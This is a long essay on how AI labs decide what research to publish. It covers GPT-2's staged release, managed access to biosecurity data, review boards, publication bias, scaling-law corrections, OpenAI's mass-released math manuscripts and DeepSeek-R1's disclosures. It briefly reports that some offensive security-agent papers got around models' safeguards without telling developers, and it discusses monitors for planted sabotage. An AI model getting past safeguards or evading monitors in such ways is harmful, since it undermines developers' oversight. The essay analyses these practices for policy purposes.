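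From this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument still seems right for fraud and propaganda, but it is weaker for AI that attacks software, which has become a much larger part of the problem since 2020. Anthropic followed the old practice of warning manufacturers first, on a larger scale, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that defenders could prepare.

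A way around a model's safeguards is like a software flaw if the model is closed and like Blaze's locks if it is open. When a company runs the model on its own computers, its engineers can close the gap for every user at once. When people have downloaded the weights, the gap stays open in every copy whose owner doesn't want to close it. Reviewers will therefore learn more from asking how many people have to install the fix than from asking which field the result belongs to.

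### GPT-2 and staged release

The borrowed arguments came up repeatedly in the dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It wrote more convincingly than earlier models, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. The company published a paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. It withheld the larger versions and the training data and code. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November.

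OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In security research, responsible disclosure means telling a manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public, so that the manufacturer has time to fix it. But no manufacturer could repair people's trust in written text during the delay. In those nine months, OpenAI could watch how people used the smaller versions and let selected outside researchers study the larger ones.

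Other researchers objected. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, reproduced the full model and published it before OpenAI did, to show that withholding it was futile. They did show that secrecy couldn't last against trained people with enough computing power, but most people who write fake reviews don't have that training.

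In its final report in November, OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also said that readers found the model's writing convincing and that outside researchers had been able to retrain it to produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on without other checks. The lack of observed misuse doesn't settle whether the caution was necessary, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have discouraged some people, or OpenAI may have missed cases that looked like ordinary writing.

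Critics said the caution had hindered research. For nine months most outsiders couldn't examine the full model for bias or build detectors from its output, and some spent their time rebuilding it. Defenders replied that the model mattered less than the practice researchers got in reviewing their work before release. There is some evidence for this. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes a dinner that OpenAI and the Partnership on AI hosted in March 2019, where researchers played the review panel of an imaginary company. The panels considered breakthroughs in fake video and in finding software flaws, and participants concluded that a review could usually delay publication but not prevent it. In a survey of 20 researchers afterwards, some preferred openness in almost every case, others review before publication, and others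 sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that any restrictions should follow a common standard.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, began asking authors for a statement about the broader impact of their work. Google DeepMind set up a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers. GPT-2 was only one reason for these changes, but it gave people a concrete case to argue about.

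Frontier labs now mostly give access to a model in stages and keep its weights. This has a large advantage over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2's weights in 2019, because a company can withdraw access or add safeguards if a stage goes badly. Labs that do release weights can test for misuse first. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy for harmful tasks to see how capable an attacker could make it. Such a test can reveal a danger before anyone outside the lab has the model, although future attackers may have better techniques than the testers.

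### Managed access to hazardous data

A case from biology shows how a lab can publish a result while restricting the dangerous part. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything harmful. Researchers led by a team at Microsoft tested whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that the software would miss, and thousands went undetected. The researchers and the companies then improved the software and deployed the new version. They reported the work in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

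There was less reason for pessimism about this finding than Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between software and biology would suggest, because a protein design is harmless until somebody makes it, and most people who want DNA have to order it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which describes the process behind the fix, calls DNA synthesis a key choke point for this reason. A small number of companies could install the fix. Staff from several of them, including the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, helped to write it, according to Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project*.

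Other scientists still needed the sensitive data and code to check the result. The team gave both to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which began work in 2024. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* traces IBBIS to a 2020 call for a common international method of checking DNA orders. IBBIS also offers free screening software.

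Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, described the conditions for access when the paper appeared. Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. The team sorted the material into tiers by hazard, from fairly safe summaries to the complete software, so an applicant can receive only what the project needs. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS may open up material once the danger has passed, and may transfer it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. An endowment from Microsoft funds this work.

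These arrangements avoid several common weaknesses. IBBIS has no competing product to protect, the money doesn't depend on annual grants, and secrecy can end. But the committee can verify applicants' identities much better than it can check what they do with the data afterwards. It will also approve scientists at famous universities more easily than equally honest ones at institutions it doesn't know.

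The repair may not last as long as a software patch usually does. In July 2026 Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, largely the same team, published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. AI design tools will also presumably keep improving. Data that would be safe to release after a permanent repair may have to stay restricted if attackers could use them to get around the next version.

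Managed access can also cover biological AI tools, which Carter and Butchello (2026) sort into four levels of risk in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Anyone could use the safest tools without a check, while users of the most dangerous would have to document their project and have an institution oversee it. The checks also depend on the kind of access. A developer who lets people use a tool online, without downloading its weights, can admit more people for the same risk.

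Sometimes defenders don't need to see the hazardous information. The Secure DNA Project, which began at MIT in 2019, encrypts both a customer's DNA order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. The manufacturer learns whether there is a match, but nobody can read the list and use it as a guide.

### Who should carry out the review

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends sharing the work of review across the whole field. Authors would describe the likely consequences of their research, managers would review projects early and praise researchers who find problems in their own work, and conferences would judge risk separately from scientific quality. This separation helps because a specialist in training methods may know nothing about fraud or biology. But the Partnership acknowledges that experts who can assess consequences are hard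 to find. It also warns that its recommendations could curtail research, cause resentment if institutions apply them badly, and create a false sense of security.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) proposes a review board inside each frontier lab, with at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would first read each paper's abstract and exempt papers that obviously carry no serious risk. They would study the rest, consider alternatives to full release and advise the lab's leaders to publish, withhold or publish in part. The paper suggests a deadline of perhaps two weeks. It expects only three to ten decisions to need a full review, based on the number of papers that labs published in 2022.

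They also propose a "responsive release" system for dangerous findings. Researchers write the paper and store it privately with proof of its date, then publish it when another team announces something similar or, if they choose, after a set time. Robert Hooke used a similar method in the seventeenth century, publishing his law of springs as an anagram so that he could claim it later. The system protects some of the researchers' credit, but the paper helps nobody until another group has already done the same work. It therefore suits findings dangerous enough to justify that duplication.

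*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes the opposite default, in which safety researchers publish their evidence unless a committee approves an exception. The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside specialist. They complete and sign a five-part form for each item they want to withhold.

1. Who could misuse the item, how, and on what scale.
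2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether removing details, combining data or checking applicants would reduce the risk.
4. Which level of release they have chosen: public, public with parts removed, restricted to approved people, or delayed.
5. A date or condition for considering the decision again.

Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. If the committee does restrict a result, it publishes a short record with its members' names, the kind of material withheld, the level of release and the date for reconsideration. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the choice of members or a failure to reconsider on time. A new committee decides the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

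Wasil and colleagues' boards mainly protect against publishing too much, while Navaie's committee mainly protects against withholding too much. A lab could use both, since papers on ordinary model behaviour and papers on biological hazards don't need the same default. Navaie's public record would also address safety hoarding, because outsiders could count the restrictions, see who approved them and notice when one was no longer justified, though they still couldn't read the withheld work.

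### Recognising a risk and acting on it

Asking researchers to write about risks doesn't guarantee that they will reduce those risks. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Security professionals use such agents to find weaknesses before criminals do, but anyone with a copy can use it to attack someone else.

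| What the paper reports | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment itself safe | 91% |
| The possibility of misuse | 57% |
| Public release of the code | 39% |
| Getting around an AI model's safeguards | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| Withholding or restricting code for security reasons | 7% |

Of the 31 papers that mentioned misuse, Happe and Cito found that 7 reported a concrete measure, meaning specific advice for defenders, restricted access or a report to the affected companies. Another 9 gave only general advice, such as securing systems properly, and 15 offered nothing. None of the papers that got around a model's safeguards mentioned telling the model's developer, though a single message might have let the developer close the gap for all users.

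Authors who released their code or prompts mentioned misuse more often than those who didn't (70% of papers compared with 44%). They evidently either decided that openness was worth the danger or treated the discussion as a formality. Only two papers acknowledged that better AI models would make their agents more dangerous. This is a serious omission, because an attacker can connect a published agent from 2023 to a much stronger model today.

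The figures are based on what authors reported, so they miss unreported precautions. Many authors didn't say whether their code was available, and some may have kept it private for safety. General advice may also be adequate when an agent uses only well-known attacks. In a very generous count, Happe and Cito treated all unreleased code as a precaution and found countermeasures in 70% of papers, while assuming that 96% had recognised the risk. Most of the gap between recognising the risk and taking precautions therefore depends on how one interprets authors' silence, but some of it remains even in this count.

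Major security conferences have tightened their rules for 2026. USENIX Security, for example, requires authors to describe how they reduced each harm or to list the harms that remain. All six conferences in the study may reject papers that don't comply with their rules. Happe and Cito doubt that this will close the gap, since authors can satisfy most of the requirements by writing more. A review would have more effect if it ended with a task for each risk, such as reporting a weakness in a model's safeguards to its maker, and the paper couldn't be published until every task was done.

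### Where reviews go wrong

A review at the time of publication is often too late. By then the researchers have spent months on the work, colleagues have seen drafts, and the dangerous files could leak. The participants at the 2019 dinner thought it easier to change a project at the design stage, and Wasil and colleagues want researchers to contact the board before starting a project, particularly before a large training run. A board that hears about a project early can suggest a safer way to answer the same question, such as testing a detector on harmless examples. But early reviewers have less information, so they also need to look again when a result is unexpected.

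Reviewers may also have a personal stake in the decision. Staff on an internal board might fear retaliation if they object to a paper their managers are excited about. Navaie's committee includes the lead researcher, who wants to publish. In a company, the internal safety team can replace the outside specialist when the relevant knowledge is proprietary. It helps that he requires a named external reviewer when researchers claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk, but for less important claims, a company could still fill most of the seats with its own employees. Their own interests might lead them to withhold too much, since a finding that worries the safety team may also be one that competitors would want.

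A restriction can also continue because nobody is responsible for ending it. The file can stay locked even after the person who understood the danger has left, engineers have repaired the flaw, and another lab has published the same finding. Navaie's date for reconsideration is a good remedy because it commits the lab to making a decision without committing it to release the result. If the danger remains on that date, the committee can renew the restriction, but it has to give its reasons again and sign them.

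## Writing up a partial result so that others can rely on it

Once a lab decides an unfinished finding is safe to publish, it has to tell readers how far they can trust it. Other researchers may spend months building on the result, often without being able to question the people who produced it. They need to know what the lab tried, what failed, what it left out, how many times it ran each test, and who checked the result.

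Suppose the lab with the cheap monitor reports that the monitor caught 95% of the planted acts of sabotage. If it caught 19 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. If it caught 190 out of 200, the range is 91% to 97%. A safety team could replace its expensive monitor based on the second result, but would be rash to do so based on the first. Readers also need to know whether the researchers adjusted the monitor until it caught these particular acts, because a monitor adjusted that way would probably do worse on new ones.

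If the lab removes something for safety, such as the prompts that produced the sabotage, it should mark the omission and say which claims readers can no longer check. It should mark any edits to an outside evaluator's report in the same way. Otherwise someone who fails to reproduce the result can't tell whether the result is wrong or the lab left out something they needed.

Safety papers rarely report that anyone else has checked them. In a pilot study, Navaie looked for five signs of careful reporting in ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals compatible with human values. Nine papers discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie scored the papers alone and the sample is tiny, but the upper end of his 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing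 such a check is only 28%. A frank limitations section is a poor substitute for checking by a second team, because authors can list only the problems they have thought of.

### The cost of publishing only successes

Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas for stopping models from hiding their mistakes, and 10 of them work. Its test detects 80% of the ideas that work and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. The average results are as follows.

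| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Idea works | 8 | 2 |
| Idea doesn't work | 4.5 | 85.5 |

If the lab publishes only its successes, 4.5 out of 12.5, or 36%, are false, even though it reported each one honestly. Readers can't tell this from the successes alone. If the lab had found the same 12.5 successes among only 20 ideas, about 2% would be false.

Publishing the number of failures lets readers tell these cases apart. If a share x of the ideas work, the share that passes is

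0.8x + 0.05(1 − x).

Here 12.5% passed, so x is 10%, and readers can work out that about a third of the successes are probably false. They need the test's error rates to do this, so the lab should report those too. It can estimate the 5% false positive rate by running the test on changes it knows have no effect.

Unreported repetitions cause the same problem. If a lab tests a useless idea five times and reports only the best run, the chance of a false success rises from 5% to 23%. The chance is also 23% if five labs each test the idea once and only those that succeed publish, even though none of them has been dishonest.

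Repeating the successful tests removes most of the false successes with little extra work. If a second team retests the 12.5 successes, on average 6.4 of the good ideas and 0.2 of the bad ones pass, so only about 3% of the remaining successes are false. The second team runs an eighth as many tests as the first, but it also wrongly rejects 1.6 good ideas.

Failures can be misleading too. In the example, only 2 of the 87.5 failed ideas actually work, but if half of all the ideas worked, 17% of the failures would be ideas that work. So a note about a failure needs as much detail as a report of a success, including the size of the model and how hard the team tried to make the idea work. Other labs could reasonably abandon an idea that failed on three large models after weeks of adjustment, but not one that failed once on a small model.

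### How the scaling laws were wrong, and who found out

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, training data and compute. Publication first spread a mistake about them and then helped others find it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several labs then trained huge models on relatively little text.

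Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with roughly the compute that DeepMind had used for its larger model Gopher.

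| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. It also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

The correction contained an error of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance in three ways, and the third was to fit the formula

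L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Training compute, C, is roughly proportional to N × D, so the best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α + β)). The fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the exponent is about 0.45, compared with about 0.5 from the other two methods.

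In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues repeated this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*. DeepMind hadn't released the data, so they recovered the points from a figure in the original paper. They found the published margins of error implausibly narrow, because such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit gave an exponent of 0.51, which brought it into line with the other two methods and left DeepMind's main advice unchanged. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that their fitting program had stopped too early.

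Publication clearly spread Kaplan's error, since other companies followed his team's advice for about two years. But it also allowed researchers to find the cause. In another 2024 paper, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed one part of the procedure at a time until the result matched Hoffmann's. They traced the difference to how Kaplan's team had counted compute, how slowly it had started each training run, and its use of similar settings for models of very different sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the schedule for reducing the size of training steps, but that turned out to matter little. Outsiders could not have settled this if OpenAI had published its advice without the method.

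If OpenAI had published nothing, some labs might have found the right balance sooner, while others might have repeated expensive experiments. Nobody can say which effect would have been larger. It is clearer what labs should publish with a result. If Hoffmann's paper had included a table of its 400 training runs, anyone could have redone the fit in an afternoon, and the error might not have lasted two years.

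### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

Kaplan's team published one set of findings, which other labs had good reason to test. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once on 6 October 2026, all produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company sorted them into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

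Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports Lean proofs for 300 main results across the 719 manuscripts that remained after early withdrawals, or about 42%. About 419 manuscripts had no Lean proof of their main result.

OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), it described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, and promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones available. But in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI left out the warning and the 42%, and mentioned only Lean proofs of "many" results. Labs should put such warnings beside the claim, because many readers will never open the repository.

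OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is weak evidence about manuscripts that nobody has read closely. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most to be correct or repairable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

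The result that experts have examined most closely concerns the Riemann zeta function, which helps describe how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's non-trivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. One manuscript claims the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8, and another claims the same for 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, reports that Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 proof was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

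A person had edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it readable, which probably helped experts, though its importance would have attracted them anyway. By contrast, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

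### The missing failures

The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of them led to publishable results and about 6% to claimed full solutions. Giving that total improved on OpenAI's earlier practice. When the company announced ten mathematical results in August, it admitted that other attempts had failed but, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out, didn't say how many. In September it claimed it had solved more than 100 open problems but didn't name them, and mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim.

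Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The list would show mathematicians which kinds of problem are still beyond the model, and they can't learn this from a total. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the list would also need to separate failures from successes that the company left out. A failure after a few hours of computing would still be weak evidence that a problem is hard.

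The number of failures also affects how far readers should trust the proofs that have no Lean version. According to thezvi, the prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. If the model therefore wrote a plausible argument for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it couldn't solve, and OpenAI's selection process wrongly accepted 1% of them, about 36 of the published solutions would be false. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real error rate, but the company could estimate it by having specialists check a random sample.

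A lab will find it harder to report only its successes when someone else has chosen a fixed set of problems. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge designed by mathematicians, and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The number of problems was known from the start, so a missing solution would have been obvious.

Readers also lack most of what they would need to judge how the model worked. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing where it came from, but they can't check OpenAI's claim that a single prompt to a single AI agent produced nearly every paper. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model to reproduce its results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds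 more results on major math problems*.

### What a computer check leaves to people

A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Epoch AI notes that such a proof is enough to trust an AI's solution only if somebody has translated the original problem into Lean correctly. Lean would also accept a proof of a slightly easier statement. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed four days after OpenAI's release that the translated statements matched the original problems.

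The paper may also differ from the Lean proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably safe to use, but anyone adapting the paper's method can't rely on the Lean check.

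People can still check part of a result when the argument is too long to read. Five physicists did this for a later proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. They confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. This is a good way to label a partly checked result, because readers can see exactly which part the physicists vouch for.

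Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer. A computer can confirm that a program runs and produces the numbers in a table, but it can't confirm that a monitor will catch kinds of sabotage nobody has thought of.

### Who pays for the checking

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each mathematical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If checking a manuscript takes a month of work by a specialist who costs $10,000 a month, the check costs at least ten times as much as producing the result. At that rate, checking the 419 manuscripts without a formal proof would take about 35 years of specialists' time, or about eight years if each check took only a week.

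Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argue that this burden falls on a community with very little attention to spare. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis claimed that people come to believe a theorem only after mathematicians have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and points out that posting a result isn't the same as submitting it to that process. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit makes a similar complaint in *Slopocalypse* and adds that the collection was so badly organised that he had trouble finding papers in it.

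Their criticism is strongest for the manuscripts that have no Lean proof and are hard to read. If a theorem has a correctly translated Lean proof, another mathematician can use it without reading every line. No one has to read all 722 manuscripts, and specialists quickly turned to the zeta result because it was important. The danger is greater for modest results, which may go unread for years while other AI systems cite and build on them.

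A lab can reduce this burden by publishing in smaller batches, editing its papers properly, and paying for independent checks. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted recommended that AI companies fund the experts who analyse their results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI-produced results, but not specifically for checking the 722 manuscripts. Paying for checks would also make a lab more selective, because each doubtful result it released would cost it money. The experts would need to be free to publish their findings, including any errors in the lab's work.

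### Labelling a partial result

A short label at the top of the paper can tell readers most of what they need to know:

1. **Claim:** what the lab found, and which part of the larger problem remains open.
2. **Attempts:** how many ideas, models and runs the lab tried, and how it chose the ones it reports.
3. **Failures:** what didn't work, and how hard the lab tried.
4. **Uncertainty:** the range of values consistent with the data, and the test's known error rates.
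5. **Checks:** who checked which part, how, and whether they work for the lab.
6. **Earlier work:** whose ideas the result builds on.
7. **Omissions:** what the lab removed, why, and what readers can't verify as a result.
8. **Corrections:** where to report an error, and where to find earlier versions.

The sixth item can matter as much as the others. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August had used recent ideas from other mathematicians without citing them properly. OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Such an omission denies people credit and also hides the papers a reader would use to check the argument.

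An incomplete result can still be ready to publish. Vale gives the example of Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein, who explained an inherited form of high cholesterol in three papers in 1973 and 1974. Each paper solved a separate piece of the problem, so readers could use the first before the third came out.

A result is probably premature if the effect disappears when a colleague repeats the experiment, or if nobody has tried to repeat it. It is also too early to publish if the researchers can't say how many attempts they made, if the margins of error are too narrow for the number of runs, or if the written explanation doesn't match the code. A lab that wants to announce a finding before it can show any evidence should usually wait. Labs should be especially careful with results that their own later papers depend on, and have someone else check those results before publishing the later papers.

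## Deciding how much of a method to publish

A lab that has invented a method must decide how much of it to share. It could publish anything from a one-sentence announcement that the method works to a trained model that anyone can download. Each level of detail saves other groups a different kind of work.

| What the lab publishes | What another group no longer has to do | What it still has to do |
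|---|---|---|
| The bare claim that something works | Decide whether the goal is achievable | Find a method |
| The idea behind it | Choose among possible methods | Work out the steps, settings and data |
| The recipe, with steps and settings | Experiment with settings | Write the software and collect the data |
| The code and data | Write and debug the software | Pay for the training |
| The trained model | Train a model | Work out why it behaves as it does |

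A lab can skip levels, and many release a trained model without the recipe. This suits people who only want to use the model, but it doesn't let other groups apply the method to their own models.

### Why a bare claim helps

Suppose a group can think of five ways to make a model better at mathematics, and testing each one takes three months. The group thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them works and a 50% chance that none does. After four failures, the chance that the fifth works is only one in six, and many groups would have given up by then. If another lab announces that one of the five worked, a group that has already ruled out four knows that the fifth works. If the announcement also reveals which one, a group that is just starting needs three months instead of an average of nine.

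In September 2024, OpenAI revealed part of its method for training its model o1. It said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train o1 to reason at length before answering. It also published graphs showing that o1's score on a mathematics competition rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI didn't describe the data, the rewards or the algorithm. It also hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

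Other groups now knew that long reasoning was worth pursuing, but there were several ways to do it. Some researchers had rewarded each step of a solution separately, and others had searched through possible solutions the way a chess program searches through moves. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as o1.

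The announcement doesn't fully explain this. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it was already working in the right direction. Some of o1's knowledge may also have reached DeepSeek through the model's outputs. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it hadn't added them on purpose.

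### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explained how the company had trained its model. The central idea is simple enough to describe in a paragraph. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. Training then makes the better answers in each group more likely. The strength of the push for answer i is its advantage,

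A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is the answer's reward.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the group provides no training signal. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for a second model, about as large as the first, which the usual alternative uses to estimate how well each answer should do.

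Guo and colleagues first applied this to a model that had not been trained on worked examples for the purpose. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The output of this version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed languages, so they trained R1 first on thousands of readable examples, then with reinforcement learning, then on a larger set of examples, and finally with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for o1.

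They also described what hadn't worked. According to the survey *Toward large reasoning models*, they reported that individual reasoning steps were hard to define and label, and that there were too many possible solutions for a search like a chess program's. Knowing this could save other groups months, but it doesn't rule out labeling steps or searching through solutions. The same survey describes rStar-Math, a project that used both to train small models.

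DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, but withheld much of the rest. In *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out that the code for filtering the data and training the model was missing, and called it the "secret sauce". The company disclosed more in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

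| | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and rules for rewards | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Learning rates, batch sizes, number of steps | No | Yes |
| Amount and kinds of training data | Partly | Yes |
| The training data | No | Samples |
| Cost and hardware | No | Yes |
| Training code | No | No |

DeepSeek calculated that training R1 took 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which at $2 an hour comes to a surprisingly low $294,000. That excludes both the earlier trials on a smaller model and the cost of the base model, which was about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek had already released the base model, so a group using its method didn't need to spend the $6 million again. A published method is much less useful to outsiders if it starts from something they can't get.

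Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose R1's cost and hardware, according to Heise's *Deepseek-R1*. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand" so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. An AI governance researcher was less satisfied, and in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* called for independent audits and structured documentation of the data. Reviewers are well placed to judge whether a method is fully described, because its inventors often can't tell which details others will miss.

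### How soon others reproduced it

The idea took days to reproduce on a small scale. Later in January, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on a number game. The model learned to check and revise its guesses, and they reported spending less than $30. The game is much easier than competition mathematics, so the result confirmed the idea but not R1's scores.

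Reproducing the whole recipe was much harder. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, started a project to do it that same month. Its *Open-R1* called the recipe behind o1 "a well kept secret" and credited DeepSeek with outlining the key steps. The engineers hoped to finish in a few weeks, using a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 chips, according to TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025). Elie Bakouch, one of the engineers, told TechCrunch that the missing training code and instructions made R1 hard to study in depth.

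In May, four months later, Hugging Face announced that it had completed the first of its three steps. It had collected 350,000 of R1's worked solutions and used them to train a small model that roughly matched DeepSeek's own small version. The two remaining steps, which were to reproduce the reinforcement learning, took longer. Hugging Face could use the trained model for the first step but had only the description for the other two.

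In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University measured how much the missing details mattered by applying DeepSeek's algorithm to a model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 30% on AIME, although DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. Four changes raised the score to 50%, and the team published its code and data. One change loosened the limit on how far a single update can move the model. Six months later, DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* that it had set a very loose limit of 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, where 0.2 is common, and that a tighter limit could make the model worse. DeepSeek could have told outsiders this in a line and saved them the time they spent working it out.

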